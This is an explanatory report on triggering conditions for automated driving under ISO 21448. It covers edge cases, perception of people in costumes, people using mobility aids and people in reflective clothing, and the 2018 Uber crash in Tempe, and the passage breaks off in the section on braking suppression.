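# Triggering events for self-driving vehicles: unfamiliar objects and unusual situations on open roads

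## What a triggering event is and how it leads to a failure

A triggering event is a condition on the road that activates a weakness in a self-driving vehicle and so contributes to hazardous behaviour, although no part of the vehicle has failed. Examples include a crowd in costume, a flooded lane and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The term comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose ISO 21448 is the main standard on this kind of safety for road vehicles. The term lets engineers distinguish the condition on the road from the weakness in the vehicle that made it dangerous.

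### The parts of an automated driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. The system works in a loop that repeats many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Learned perception, which recognises objects using models trained on recorded examples, turns these data into a list of nearby road users and objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck". In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) distinguish errors in this list by state (such as a speed estimate that is too low), existence (such as a missing road user) and class (such as a pedestrian listed as a cyclist).

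A prediction module estimates where each listed object will go next. A planning module then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, drive and braking. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a motorway planner that receives a new object list every 50 milliseconds, with predictions reaching six seconds ahead.

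A self-driving car can perceive its surroundings correctly and still drive badly. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test car turning right at a T-junction. Its cameras detected a pedestrian and tracked them correctly, but the system did not predict that the pedestrian would cross, and the car kept its speed until the human driver took over.

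Robotaxi companies also use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. For example, when the system has low confidence about the colour of a traffic light, it can send the question to an assistant. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman therefore describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver.

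The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather conditions, speeds and times in which a system is approved to drive. Conrad and Schildbach define one for their planner. It covers German divided motorways, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, winds below force 8 and speeds up to 130 km/h, and it excludes pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles driving backwards. An operator can enforce some of these limits. Others are expectations about the world that can turn out to be wrong, for example when a person climbs out of a broken-down car on the motorway.

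When a human is driving, it is the human's job to notice that the vehicle has left its domain. Without a driver, according to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), that job falls by default to the system, which must then also do something acceptably safe, for instance when torrential rain arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. Zhang, Tao and colleagues knew of no method that defines a domain completely (*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, 2021), so it can be hard to tell whether the system has a weakness inside its domain or has left it.

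### Safety when no part has failed

Car makers have long had a standard for functional safety, the ISO 26262 series. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Typical faults are a flipped bit in memory or a software deadlock, and the usual defences are error-correcting codes, watchdog monitors and spare components. The series is based on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

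The assumption fails for a vehicle that has to interpret its surroundings. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk caused by functional insufficiencies. ISO (2022) defines two types of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the designers asked for the wrong thing or left something out, such as an uncommon road sign missing from the requirements. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier.

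Faults and functional insufficiencies need different defences. A spare computer can take over when the main one crashes, but if it runs the same models on the same images, it will misread the same signs. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a type of systematic fault, but it treats them separately because they need their own countermeasures.

Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements, cases in which automated driving ended during a road test, that companies had reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Functional insufficiencies had caused five times as many as faults had. The ratio is rough because companies describe disengagements in differing detail and often ambiguously, but a great many would have to be misclassified for faults to be the more common cause. The data also cover only test vehicles from some years ago.

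### From "triggering event" to "triggering condition"

ISO published the first version of the SOTIF document, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a forerunner of a full standard. It defined a triggering event as the specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event" (ISO, 2019). The full standard, published in June 2022, replaced the term with "triggering condition" and changed the definition, so that the system reaction now contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a driver-assistance feature.

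ISO's foreword gives only a general reason for changing "event" to "condition", which is that the committee reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model. "Condition" does fit better, because the standard defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, like a tree falling on the street, whereas low sun or a wet road lasts. A note to the 2022 definition also allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

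Both editions use the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The 2019 text doesn't explain the example further, so a reader could take the misreading itself for the triggering event. In 2022 ISO added that the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misreading, and that the classifier's poor accuracy is a separate element, the performance insufficiency.

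The 2019 document was meant mainly for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human watches the road throughout. The 2022 standard covers levels 1 to 5, includes remote assistance where it can lead to hazards, and adds a clause on monitoring after release.

Usage is still inconsistent. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, gives the 2019 definition under the 2022 name. A second edition of the standard is also in preparation, and ISO opened the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. This report uses "triggering event" with the 2022 meaning, because it remains the more convenient term for incidents on the road.

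### How a condition on the road becomes a crash

Conrad and Schildbach give an example of how a triggering event leads to a failure. A car has lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its forward radar has a field of view that is too narrow for curved roads. This has no effect for most of the drive, until the car enters a curve where a slower car is travelling in the same lane. The radar detects the slower car late, so the system brakes late and the car hits it from behind.

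On a curve of radius R, a car at distance d along the lane lies at an angle of d/(2R) radians from the direction of travel. A radar that covers an angle θ to each side therefore detects the car only when d is at most 2Rθ. If θ is 5 degrees (0.087 radians), a value chosen for illustration, the radar reaches about 175 metres along the lane on a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, but only about 52 metres on a curve with a radius of 300 metres. If the self-driving car is doing 100 km/h and the one ahead 30 km/h, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared will match their speeds after the gap has shrunk by 63 metres. The radar's reach leaves ample room for this on the gentle curve but not enough on the tight one.

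In the standard's terms, the chain runs as follows.

1. The scenario contains a triggering event: a slower car ahead in the lane, on a tight curve.
2. The event activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the system, here the radar's narrow field of view.
3. The element gives a wrong or missing output. ISO calls this an output insufficiency, and in the example it is the late detection.
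4. The output, alone or together with others, leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle: it brakes too late.
5. The behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Harm follows if someone is exposed to it and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

The curve and the slow car form a triggering event only in combination. The radar would have found the car on a straight stretch, and without the car there would have been nothing to hit. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which sets out an error model for driving automation, treats missed objects the same way. The triggering condition includes the object itself and whatever else kept the detector from finding it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

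The chain can also stop before it leads to hazardous behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera that loses the vehicle ahead in a single frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software downstream still has the vehicle's position from earlier frames and will very likely fill the gap, so the car behaves normally. ISO calls this kind of weakness a multiple-point insufficiency, meaning one that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. This is one reason why finding a perception error is not enough to explain a crash. The same weakness may have produced the same error many times before without consequence.

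A vehicle can behave hazardously by continuing to drive as normal. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The system has only a limited ability to observe the load of a vehicle in front, which is a performance insufficiency in sensing. It therefore keeps its ordinary following distance, and this is the hazardous behaviour. If the ice then falls, the truck also triggers an insufficiency of specification in planning, because the designers specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre.

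Putze and colleagues also found that the ISO standard defines "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" in terms of "hazardous behaviour", but never defines "hazardous behaviour" itself. The standard's diagrams imply a meaning, but it depends on the other three terms, so the definitions are circular. To fix this, Putze and colleagues start from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

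The ISO vocabulary defines harm as injury to persons, which Koopman and Widen think is too narrow. They cite 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. Often a vehicle had stopped because it could not handle the situation, which avoided a collision but obstructed an emergency crew. Nobody could show that any of these incidents had injured a person. Koopman and Widen would replace harm with loss, a broader term that includes damage to property and costs to others on the road. In their view, the scene that made the vehicle stop was a triggering event. Under a strict reading of the standard, one would first have to show how the delay could injure someone.

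### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts the scenarios a system may encounter into four areas, according to whether developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The labels changed between editions from "safe" and "unsafe" to "not hazardous" and "hazardous".

| Area | Name in 2019 | Name in 2022 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known safe | Known, not hazardous | Keep or enlarge it |
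| 2 | Known unsafe | Known, hazardous | Improve the function or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown unsafe | Unknown, hazardous | Discover the scenarios, which moves them to area 2 |
| 4 | Unknown safe | Unknown, not hazardous | None; ISO (2019) lists it for completeness |

The slow car on the curve starts in area 3 if nobody has thought to test the radar there. It moves to area 2 when a test drive or a crash reveals the problem, and to area 1 when the maker fits a radar with a wider field of view or lowers the speed limit in curves. It can move back if the maker fits the old radar to a new model. Whether a scenario is "hazardous" depends on the system as well as the scenario, and whether it is "known" depends on what a particular engineering team knows. A scenario that one company fixed years ago may therefore still be in area 3 for a competitor.

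Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can end. The probability of meeting the trigger and the probability of being in a place where someone can get hurt are generally not independent. A parade, for instance, brings unusual figures and crowds of pedestrians to the same street at the same time. The standard requires developers to allow for this dependence.

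Developers can evaluate the known scenarios one by one. For the unknown ones, they need a statistical argument that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard gives sixteen suggestions for evaluating this risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, reports that it gives no method or metric for determining the size of the set of hazardous scenarios.

### Edge cases and kinds of novelty

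Much of area 3 consists of what engineers and company spokespeople call edge cases. In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that occurs when one quantity is at an extreme value, and a corner case is one that occurs when two or more quantities are at extreme values at once. When discussing self-driving vehicles, people now tend to use "edge case" to mean something rare, often implying that it hardly matters.

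Koopman proposes defining an edge case as a situation that is missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it rare. An event can therefore recur often and remain an edge case for as long as the training set stays the same. Halloween and the first day of school, with its queue of parents' cars, come every year, but a system whose developers recorded no driving on those days has little relevant training data for them. Koopman's other examples include winter parkas in summer and high-visibility vests, which will be missing from the data of any company that keeps its recording cars away from construction zones.

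Engineers also use the term "out-of-distribution" for an input that differs statistically from the data a model was trained on. Koopman explains it with road surfaces. Suppose the training data contain dry days and rainy days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the two, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, and the model has no basis for a response. A patch of oil or sand on a dry road is a subtler case, because it belongs to ordinary dry-weather driving but is so infrequent that the recordings missed it. Such events form a heavy tail, in which each kind is rare but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of the risk.

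What is new about an edge case can be the object, an attribute of the object, or the combination in which familiar things appear.

Unfamiliar objects are the easiest triggering events to picture. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to jet fighters crossing the road, and few training sets will include jet fighters. A system can also miss an ordinary object because of a single attribute, such as its colour. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently recorded no driving in rain or near roadworks, where people wear such clothes.

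Combinations are harder, because each element may be well represented on its own. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian has a hand on a pole with a stop sign. If the pole is fixed, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is holding it up, they are probably a construction worker, and the vehicle should wait until they turn the sign to "slow". The two images may differ by a few pixels at the foot of the pole. Other clues help only sometimes, because the worker may not be wearing the high-visibility vest they should have on, the construction site may be round the corner, and the map may be out of date.

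In this example, a perception module could label the person, the pole and the sign correctly in both scenes, and the vehicle would still drive off at the wrong moment because it misinterpreted their arrangement. Recordings of held stop signs would help, though more recordings of stop signs in general might not. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, with a hundred kinds of things forming 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

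A vehicle can make a mistake without meeting an edge case, although Koopman says that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect shows that it has met one. The radar on the curve has no defect, since it performs exactly as its makers specified, and more recorded driving would not widen its field of view. Edge cases also don't always cause trouble, because a model may respond sensibly to something it was never trained on. A triggering event is something that exposes a weakness, whether in the data, a sensor or the specification, while "edge case" refers only to a gap in the data.

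### The open world

Public roads are an open world, where nobody can list in advance all the objects and events a vehicle will meet, and any list would soon be out of date. Learned perception, however, often relies on a fixed set of classes. Developers choose the classes, people label examples of each, and the model learns to assign what the sensors pick up to one of them. A common design gives each class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. If an object belongs to none of the classes, the probabilities still add up to one and one class still gets the highest, so the output has the same form as it would for a familiar object. A low top probability might serve as a warning, but Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be over-confident on exactly these unfamiliar inputs.

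Adding more object classes has limited benefit, because an object's shape and material don't always show what it means. Koopman and Widen mention the yellow tape that emergency crews stretch across a street. A system may correctly classify the tape as a thin strip of plastic that poses no collision threat and drive through it, even though the tape means "keep out".

The open world also complicates the use of safety standards. Engineers normally verify a component against its specification, but perception has no full specification beyond its training set, since nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like. Hoss and colleagues trace this problem through the literature on ISO 26262. The SOTIF standard calls for repeated rounds of testing and improvement that continue after release. Koopman and Widen accept this method but doubt its premise that developers can find enough of the hazardous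 scenarios beforehand to make the vehicle acceptably safe on its first day in service. They argue that, with a heavy tail, a substantial part of the risk may still be undiscovered at that point.

The industry relies on remote assistance for the remaining cases. This works only if the system detects that it needs help, and in each of the examples above it might not. The radar shows an empty lane until it detects the slow car, and nothing obvious would prompt a request for help when a model mistakes a worker's hand-held sign for a fixed one.

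## People in costumes and unusual clothing

Some triggering events happen on known dates each year. On the evening of Halloween, 31 October, children across the United States walk from house to house dressed as ghosts, robots and superheroes. In early July, thousands of people in animal suits fill part of downtown Pittsburgh during Anthrocon, a convention for "furries", fans of cartoon-like animal characters. Koopman lists both among the local events and customs that good driving has to take into account.

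Axios' *Your guide to this year's record-breaking Anthrocon* (2025) reported that the organisers expected more than 19,000 people in July 2025, about 35% of them in costume, and more than 5,000 marchers in the parade. The parade is easier for a robotaxi operator to handle than the rest of the convention, because the operator knows the route in advance and can exclude those streets from the operational design domain for the afternoon. But the convention lasts four days, and its visitors stay in hotels and go to the zoo and to baseball games, so people in animal suits can turn up on streets with ordinary traffic. Parade plans can also change late. In 2026 the organisers cancelled the parade because of heat after the convention had begun, according to WPXI's *Anthrocon cancels 2026 Fursuit Parade over heat, weather concerns* (2026).

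The robotaxi company Waymo had cars driving in Pittsburgh by September 2026. It hoped to open a commercial service soon but still needed state permission to operate without a person behind the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo's autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). The next Anthrocon could therefore be the first with Waymo passengers on the surrounding streets.

### What a costume changes

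A costume can make it harder for a self-driving vehicle to detect that something is there, classify it, or predict where it will go. It can interfere with one of these tasks without affecting the others.

Camera-based pedestrian detection relies on visual patterns that recur in labelled training images, such as an upright outline, a head narrower than the shoulders and two legs that swing past each other. A costume can change most of these at once. Ears, wings or a tail alter the outline, and a mascot head can be as wide as the wearer's shoulders. A fur suit removes the usual colour boundary between shirt and trousers. A long robe or inflatable costume hides the hips and knees, and oversized feet shorten the stride, so the leg movement across video frames differs from ordinary walking.

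Pedestrian detectors may rely most on seeing a person's legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often detectors missed people with hidden joints and people with visible ones. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when the ankles, knees or hips were hidden, 12.2 points higher for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points higher for eyes, ears and nose. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people with open legs or bent knees. A low obstacle such as a parked car typically hid the legs, so these figures don't measure the effect of clothing, but they suggest that a person in a floor-length ghost costume would be harder for such detectors to find than a person in a mask.

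Lidar depends less on appearance. A person in a fox suit still produces a cluster of points with a position, height, width and speed, and a planner can steer around that cluster before the system has classified it. Classifying it is harder, because the models that classify lidar points are also trained on examples, and an inflated suit has an unusual shape in lidar too. The classification then affects the prediction. If the system classifies the person as a fixed object, it will predict that they stay still.

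Another approach is to detect fabric instead of shape. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera system for search and rescue that finds people by how their clothing reflects different wavelengths of light. Its test of changing postures had only one subject, the author, so it is weak evidence for how the system would perform on a street full of people in costumes.

In a crowd, people hide one another, so the detector has only parts of bodies to work with, and a visible tail may belong to either of two neighbours. People also dance, stop for photographs and step backwards off the kerb. Someone whose mask narrows their view may not notice a car. On Halloween, many pedestrians are children, who may run out from between parked cars.

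### What Google and Waymo have reported

Around Halloween 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, recorded children in costume by asking them to spend time around its parked cars at the company's headquarters in California. The project explained in a blog post, *Making sure our software won't get spooked by vampires* (2015), that this gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children of all shapes and sizes. It also said its cars drove more cautiously whenever they detected children, because children move unpredictably and are easily hidden behind parked cars.

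Staging the encounters made sense because the fleet was small. The Christian Science Monitor's *How kids in Halloween costumes help improve Google's self-driving cars* (2015) reported that the project was logging about 10,000 miles a week. That is about 1,400 miles a day, and only part of it would have been on streets with trick-or-treaters, so a single Halloween would have yielded few examples. Recordings from a parked car show what costumes look like from nearby, but not how well a moving car detects them at a distance or what children do when a car approaches.

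In a 2019 Halloween post, Waymo published camera video from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. The company wrote that when one of its vehicles encounters something like a group of people in dinosaur costumes dancing on a corner, the system recognises that something is unusual and proceeds more cautiously.

A self-driving system can slow down for anything strange without learning to recognise every costume. It needs only a signal that the scene is unlike its training data, such as a novelty score, and a rule for driving more slowly when that signal is strong. Waymo did not explain how its own system did this. To apply the extra caution around children, however, the system must first recognise that a small figure in a robot costume is a child.

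Neither post gives a detection rate. Judging the costume sessions would require knowing how many people in costume the cars met afterwards, how many they missed, and at what distance they first detected the others. The same figures for people in ordinary clothes on the same streets would show how much of the difficulty came from the costumes, and figures from before the sessions would show whether the practice had helped. A Halloween without incidents would not be enough evidence, because Waymo said in 2019 that its trained drivers would be extra vigilant that week, and they could have corrected the system's mistakes.

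### The 2017 experiment with "imposters"

Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, measured miss rates before and after a fix, though for people in unusual poses and situations rather than in costume. They collected 951 photographs by searching Google Images and Baidu Images for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider" and adding some pictures from an existing dataset, then marked each person by hand. The scenes include children running on the road, people tripping and people looking at their phones while crossing. They used half of the photographs for training and half for testing.

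Fewer than 500 photographs is very little data for training a neural network, so Huang and Ramanan made more images with a game engine. Their program placed four to eight human figures in front of a background photograph and randomly varied the figures' positions, poses and lighting. It chose from 20 figures, including cyclists and skateboarders, and 1,726 backgrounds.

Most random arrangements didn't resemble a dangerous street scene. To select the ones that did, Huang and Ramanan trained a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image was a real photograph from their collection. They then generated 8,000 new images and kept the ones with the highest probabilities, which they called "imposters". The method worked best with about as many imposters as real training photographs.

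Huang and Ramanan trained the detector in three rounds, first on ordinary synthetic images, then on real photographs and imposters together, and finally on the real photographs alone. For the test, they set each detector's threshold so that it raised one false alarm per ten images, then counted the people it missed.

| Detector and training data | People missed |
|---|---|
| Best earlier detector, standard street images | 54.5% |
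| New network, standard street images | 58.8% |
| New network, synthetic images only | 83.5% |
| New network, unusual photographs only | 72.4% |
| New network, synthetic images, then unusual photographs | 48.5% |
| New network, all three rounds with imposters | 42.5% |

The improvement must have come from the training data, because the new network was slightly worse than the best earlier detector when both were trained on standard images. The imposters account for about 6 points of the improvement. Most of the rest came from the simpler step of training first on synthetic images and then on the unusual photographs.

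Even after the fix, the detector missed two in five people, although the test photographs came from the same searches as the training photographs. A new kind of scene might have been harder still. The detector also performed poorly on the standard street images. Huang and Ramanan suspected that this was because the bounding boxes around people in unusual poses differ in size and proportions from those around people walking on a pavement. Detectors have improved greatly since 2017, so the miss rates are out of date. The side effect on street images is still relevant, because a developer who adds Halloween recordings to a training set has to check that ordinary pedestrians have not become harder to detect.

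### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

More recent measurements cover people who use mobility aids, whose outlines also differ from the usual pedestrian's. The main driving datasets mostly label people as pedestrians or cyclists and don't record whether a pedestrian uses a wheelchair. A good overall score for pedestrians can therefore hide a poor one for wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) reports that one dataset of more than 17,000 images does make this distinction, but the images come from hospitals and other indoor settings.

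*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents an outdoor dataset of more than 28,000 labelled frames. The researchers filmed graduate students with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, using a camera on a four-metre pole. They took seven detectors already trained on general photographs, trained them further on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. The table gives the lowest and highest average precision among the seven. This score runs from 0 to 100% and rises when a detector finds more people of the right class with fewer false alarms. A detection counts if its box overlaps the hand-drawn box enough.

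| Class | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 51.7% | 66.2% |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 62.7% | 88.9% |
| Wheelchair user and person pushing, as a group | 79.9% | 98.3% |
| Person walking with a walker | 12.4% | 71.6% |
| Person with a cane | 11.2% | 26.5% |

With training, the detectors found wheelchair users more reliably than people on foot, so an unusual outline does not necessarily make a person harder to detect. It may even help, since few other things on the road look like a wheelchair. Cane users had the lowest scores because canes are thin and the detectors confused their users with other pedestrians. This is mainly a classification error and may not affect collision avoidance, since the system still has a person in its object list. But the predicted movement will be wrong if the planner uses an ordinary walking pace and the person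 needs longer to cross.

Predicting a person's movement also requires a track, which links detections of that person over time so that the system can estimate speed and direction. Liu and colleagues combined their five best detectors with three tracking programs. The combinations produced between 407 and 1,543 tracks for a test video with 35 true tracks, and between 34 and 290 for another with 17. Each time a track breaks, the software has to start estimating the person's movement again. The better results came from a filming session that also supplied training frames, so they may overstate how well the programs would do in a new place.

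None of the students used a mobility aid in daily life, so they may have moved differently from people who do. A camera on a car is also lower than one on a four-metre pole, so other vehicles block more of its view. The results show what detectors can learn about these road users, but they don't measure how often a robotaxi misses one.

People on horseback show why the three tasks need separate tests. Lidar would register a large moving object. A detector might classify it as a person, an animal or two overlapping objects, and the planner could keep the car at a distance in each case. But a prediction based on how pedestrians move would not allow for a horse that shies at a passing car. Similar problems arise with riders of unusual vehicles who have a pedestrian's posture but travel at a cyclist's speed, and with people pushing bicycles, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe.

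### Yellow clothing and reflective strips

Clothing can also cause a failure without changing the shape of the body, as with the early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow. Koopman explains this type of failure as a false association. If the training data contain yellow road signs but nobody in a yellow raincoat, the model may treat anything yellow as a sign. This is dangerous because the vehicle may not anticipate that the person could walk into the road. Koopman doesn't name the system or give a miss rate.

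He also asks whether a system would still recognise a student as a pedestrian if their T-shirt had a large picture of a stop sign on it.

Better measurements are available for reflective clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested it on a track at night using cars with automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature that brakes if the driver fails to react. The tests did not include robotaxis, which usually have more sensors.

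*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests in which three cars from model year 2023 drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin moving across a pedestrian crossing. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. Strips in these positions help human drivers because people readily recognise the way a walking person's joints move. The crossing was unlit or had street lighting of 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux for crossings. The cars mostly used low beams.

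The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows the percentage by which each car reduced its speed before impact with low beams on, where 100% means it stopped in time.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No braking when unlit; some with street lighting | 30% unlit, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
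| White | No braking when unlit; some with street lighting | About 34% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | No braking | 53% unlit, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux | 100% |
| Reflective strips | No braking | No braking | 100% in all trials but one |

In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Mazda braked for a mannequin in plain black on an unlit road but not for the same mannequin with reflective strips, so the strips were part of the triggering event. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the bright strips as separate pieces rather than as a human figure. This is a guess, since they tested the cars from outside and had no access to the object lists. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed to brake for the mannequin with strips must have had radar, and it was evidently not enough to make that car brake.

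*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that IIHS president David Harkey called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder to detect. But the mannequin was not dressed as a road worker. Road workers wear strips on a bright fluorescent background, which might preserve the human outline. Kidd and Spivey left this question to future research.

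The American motoring association AAA tested this a few months later in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Engineers dressed a moving pedestrian dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road crews wear. They drove four cars at it at 40 km/h, with five runs for each combination of clothing and lighting.

By day, the work clothes did not worsen the results. At night, on an unlit track, successes across the four cars rose from 12 of 20 runs without the work clothes to 13 of 20 with them, but the effect depended on the car. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, whatever it wore. The Tesla Model 3 improved from four successes to five and the Chevrolet Malibu from one to three. The Honda Accord went from two successes to none, hitting the dummy at full speed without a warning in all five runs with the work clothes.

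Five runs is a small sample, so the misses could be due to chance. The Accord had reacted to ordinary clothing in three of its five night runs. If its true chance of reacting were three in five for both outfits, it would miss five times in a row about 1% of the time. The three-in-five rate is uncertain, but the CR-V's failures in the IIHS tests make chance a less likely explanation.

Honda said it would analyse the IIHS results closely to improve future models, but called the tests "non-standard", according to Streetsblog's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025). The AAA results cannot show whether Honda's work succeeded, because the Accord was a 2024 model. The IIHS tests were indeed non-standard, since the usual protocols specify the mannequin's appearance in detail. Kidd and Spivey see this as part of the problem, because a maker that develops its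 software to pass tests with one approved mannequin has little incentive to make it work for other clothing. They propose that testing organisations vary what the mannequin wears.

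## A pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

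The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Investigators used the system's recorded data and a playback of what its sensors had detected. The system had logged no failure during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. The weaknesses were in how Uber had designed the system to classify objects, predict their movement and brake.

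### The last six seconds

The northbound road had two through lanes, and two left-turn lanes were opening beside the median. The car was in the right-hand through lane, driving at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

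The table shows how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go. "Other" was its class for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | None |
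| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer past on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Detects an emergency; suppresses braking |
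| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert; plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to pass to the right of an object it predicted would stay still. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the car no longer had room to pass her on that side.

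### How changes of class erased her movement

Uber's system predicted an object's path from its earlier recorded positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on the object's class. For example, the system usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the system usually predicted that the object would stay still. When the class remained the same for a moment, a new history began to build up, but the goal the system assigned to a vehicle or bicycle was to follow the lane. It therefore predicted that Herzberg would travel beside the car, when she was about to cross in front of it. The system assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and disregarded them as obstacles unless they were directly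 in the car's path.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, attributes this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. The final report also describes identifying objects as challenging for any such system. It does not separate the effects of the bicycle, her dark coat and the street lighting.

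Herzberg's path was easy to extrapolate. The lane widths and positions in the final report imply that she walked roughly 9 metres between detection and impact, or about 1.6 metres per second. Walking in a straight line at that speed from her first recorded position, she would have entered the car's lane about 1.3 seconds before impact. This is close to the system's data, which placed her partly in the lane at 1.5 seconds. Unlike the emergency braking systems that failed to react to a mannequin in reflective strips, the car's sensors detected her early enough, but the system discarded the positions that showed she was crossing.

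### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the safety driver could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the driver when the delay began.

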